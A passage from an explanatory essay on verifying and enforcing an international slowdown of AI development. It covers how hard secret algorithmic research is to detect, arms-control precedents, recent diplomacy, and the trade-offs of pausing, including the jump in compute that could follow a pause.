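**Research on algorithms** is the hardest to detect. At current efficiency, training a model as good as GPT-2 takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single H100 can do in around two hours. That is too little computing to show up in satellite images or a chip register. MIRI's draft would therefore ban research that makes AI training more efficient or undermines verification, and would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Enforcement would require watching scientists much more closely than democracies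 usually accept, and could bring many useful ideas in computing under suspicion.

Automating AI research makes this worse. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 2% chance of exposing it in a given year. If 100 people know, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them exposes it that year. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance drops to 10%. The AI could even run on registered chips, since a permitted model searching for better algorithms would look like ordinary use.

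If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important improvements only help at large scale, however, a hidden team working on a few chips could miss them or be unable to use them. A treaty that controls large clusters would then still slow secret research, though by an unknown amount. MIRI thought its draft would be sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. If the research ban failed and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, four years from now 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today.

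Arms control gives some reason to think that an agreed slowdown could be monitored. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors were permanently stationed outside a missile plant in each other's country, much as inspectors might one day watch a chip factory. But Anthropic points out that such arrangements took decades to build, and that AI training uses general-purpose equipment. The missile treaty also collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. Cheating on an AI agreement might be more tempting, because it might give a country a lasting lead rather than just some extra missiles.

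Diplomacy is far behind these plans. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. No such agreement could stop the loop without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI.

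### Would slowing down make things better?

Even a slowdown that everybody obeyed would have drawbacks, most obviously that people would wait longer for whatever good superintelligence could do. Suppose it would bring equal benefits every year for the next 50 years. A year's delay would lose 2% of them, but it would still be worthwhile if it made a catastrophe that would destroy all the benefits about two percentage points less likely. If the benefits would last longer than 50 years, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough.

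This average hides a conflict, because someone with a fatal illness might die during that year. The sum also assumes that people use the time to reduce the risk. If safety researchers can't learn much without more capable models to study, pausing the development of those models may achieve little. The best time to slow down may therefore be when AI can do a good deal of safety research but is not yet too capable to control. Nobody can be sure of recognising that moment, and the loop may pass through it quickly.

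Another objection is that if careful companies pause, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic gave this as a reason for no longer promising to pause alone. It is a good argument against long unilateral pauses but not against short ones. A company with a six-month lead can stop for four months and still be ahead, and it will lose even less ground if its competitors depend on copying its ideas. In a close race, the leader can hardly pause at all without falling behind. But if AI speeds up the leader's research more than its competitors', its lead grows, and it can pause for longer.

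The same objection applies to a treaty, since some members might cheat and some countries might not join. How long the other members could slow down depends largely on how far behind those countries are and how many chips they can get. A coalition that controlled nearly all advanced chip production could slow down for years before a small outsider caught up. If China or the United States stayed outside, the coalition would have far less time.

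The objection about stored-up progress is more technical. If a treaty bans large training runs but chips and algorithms keep improving, the first run after the ban can be enormously bigger than the last one before it. With the growth rates used earlier, two years of stored-up progress would allow the following jumps in effective compute:

| What the pause stops | Effective compute of the first run afterwards |
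|---|---|
| Only large training runs | 127 times as large |
| Large runs and research on algorithms | 14 times as large |
| Large runs, research on algorithms and growth in spending on chips | 2.3 times as large |

Without a pause, effective compute would also have grown 127-fold in those two years, but developers would have seen several generations of models and could have learned from each. A badly designed pause might therefore replace a series of manageable steps with one dangerous leap. The leap could be even bigger if AI researchers kept improving algorithms on small experiments throughout the pause.

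The table probably exaggerates the first case, because investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for large training runs. Governments could also end a pause gradually. Five steps of about 2.6 times each would cover the whole 127-fold increase, with time to test the models after each step. The inspectors would then have to stay after training resumed, to enforce the limit at each step.
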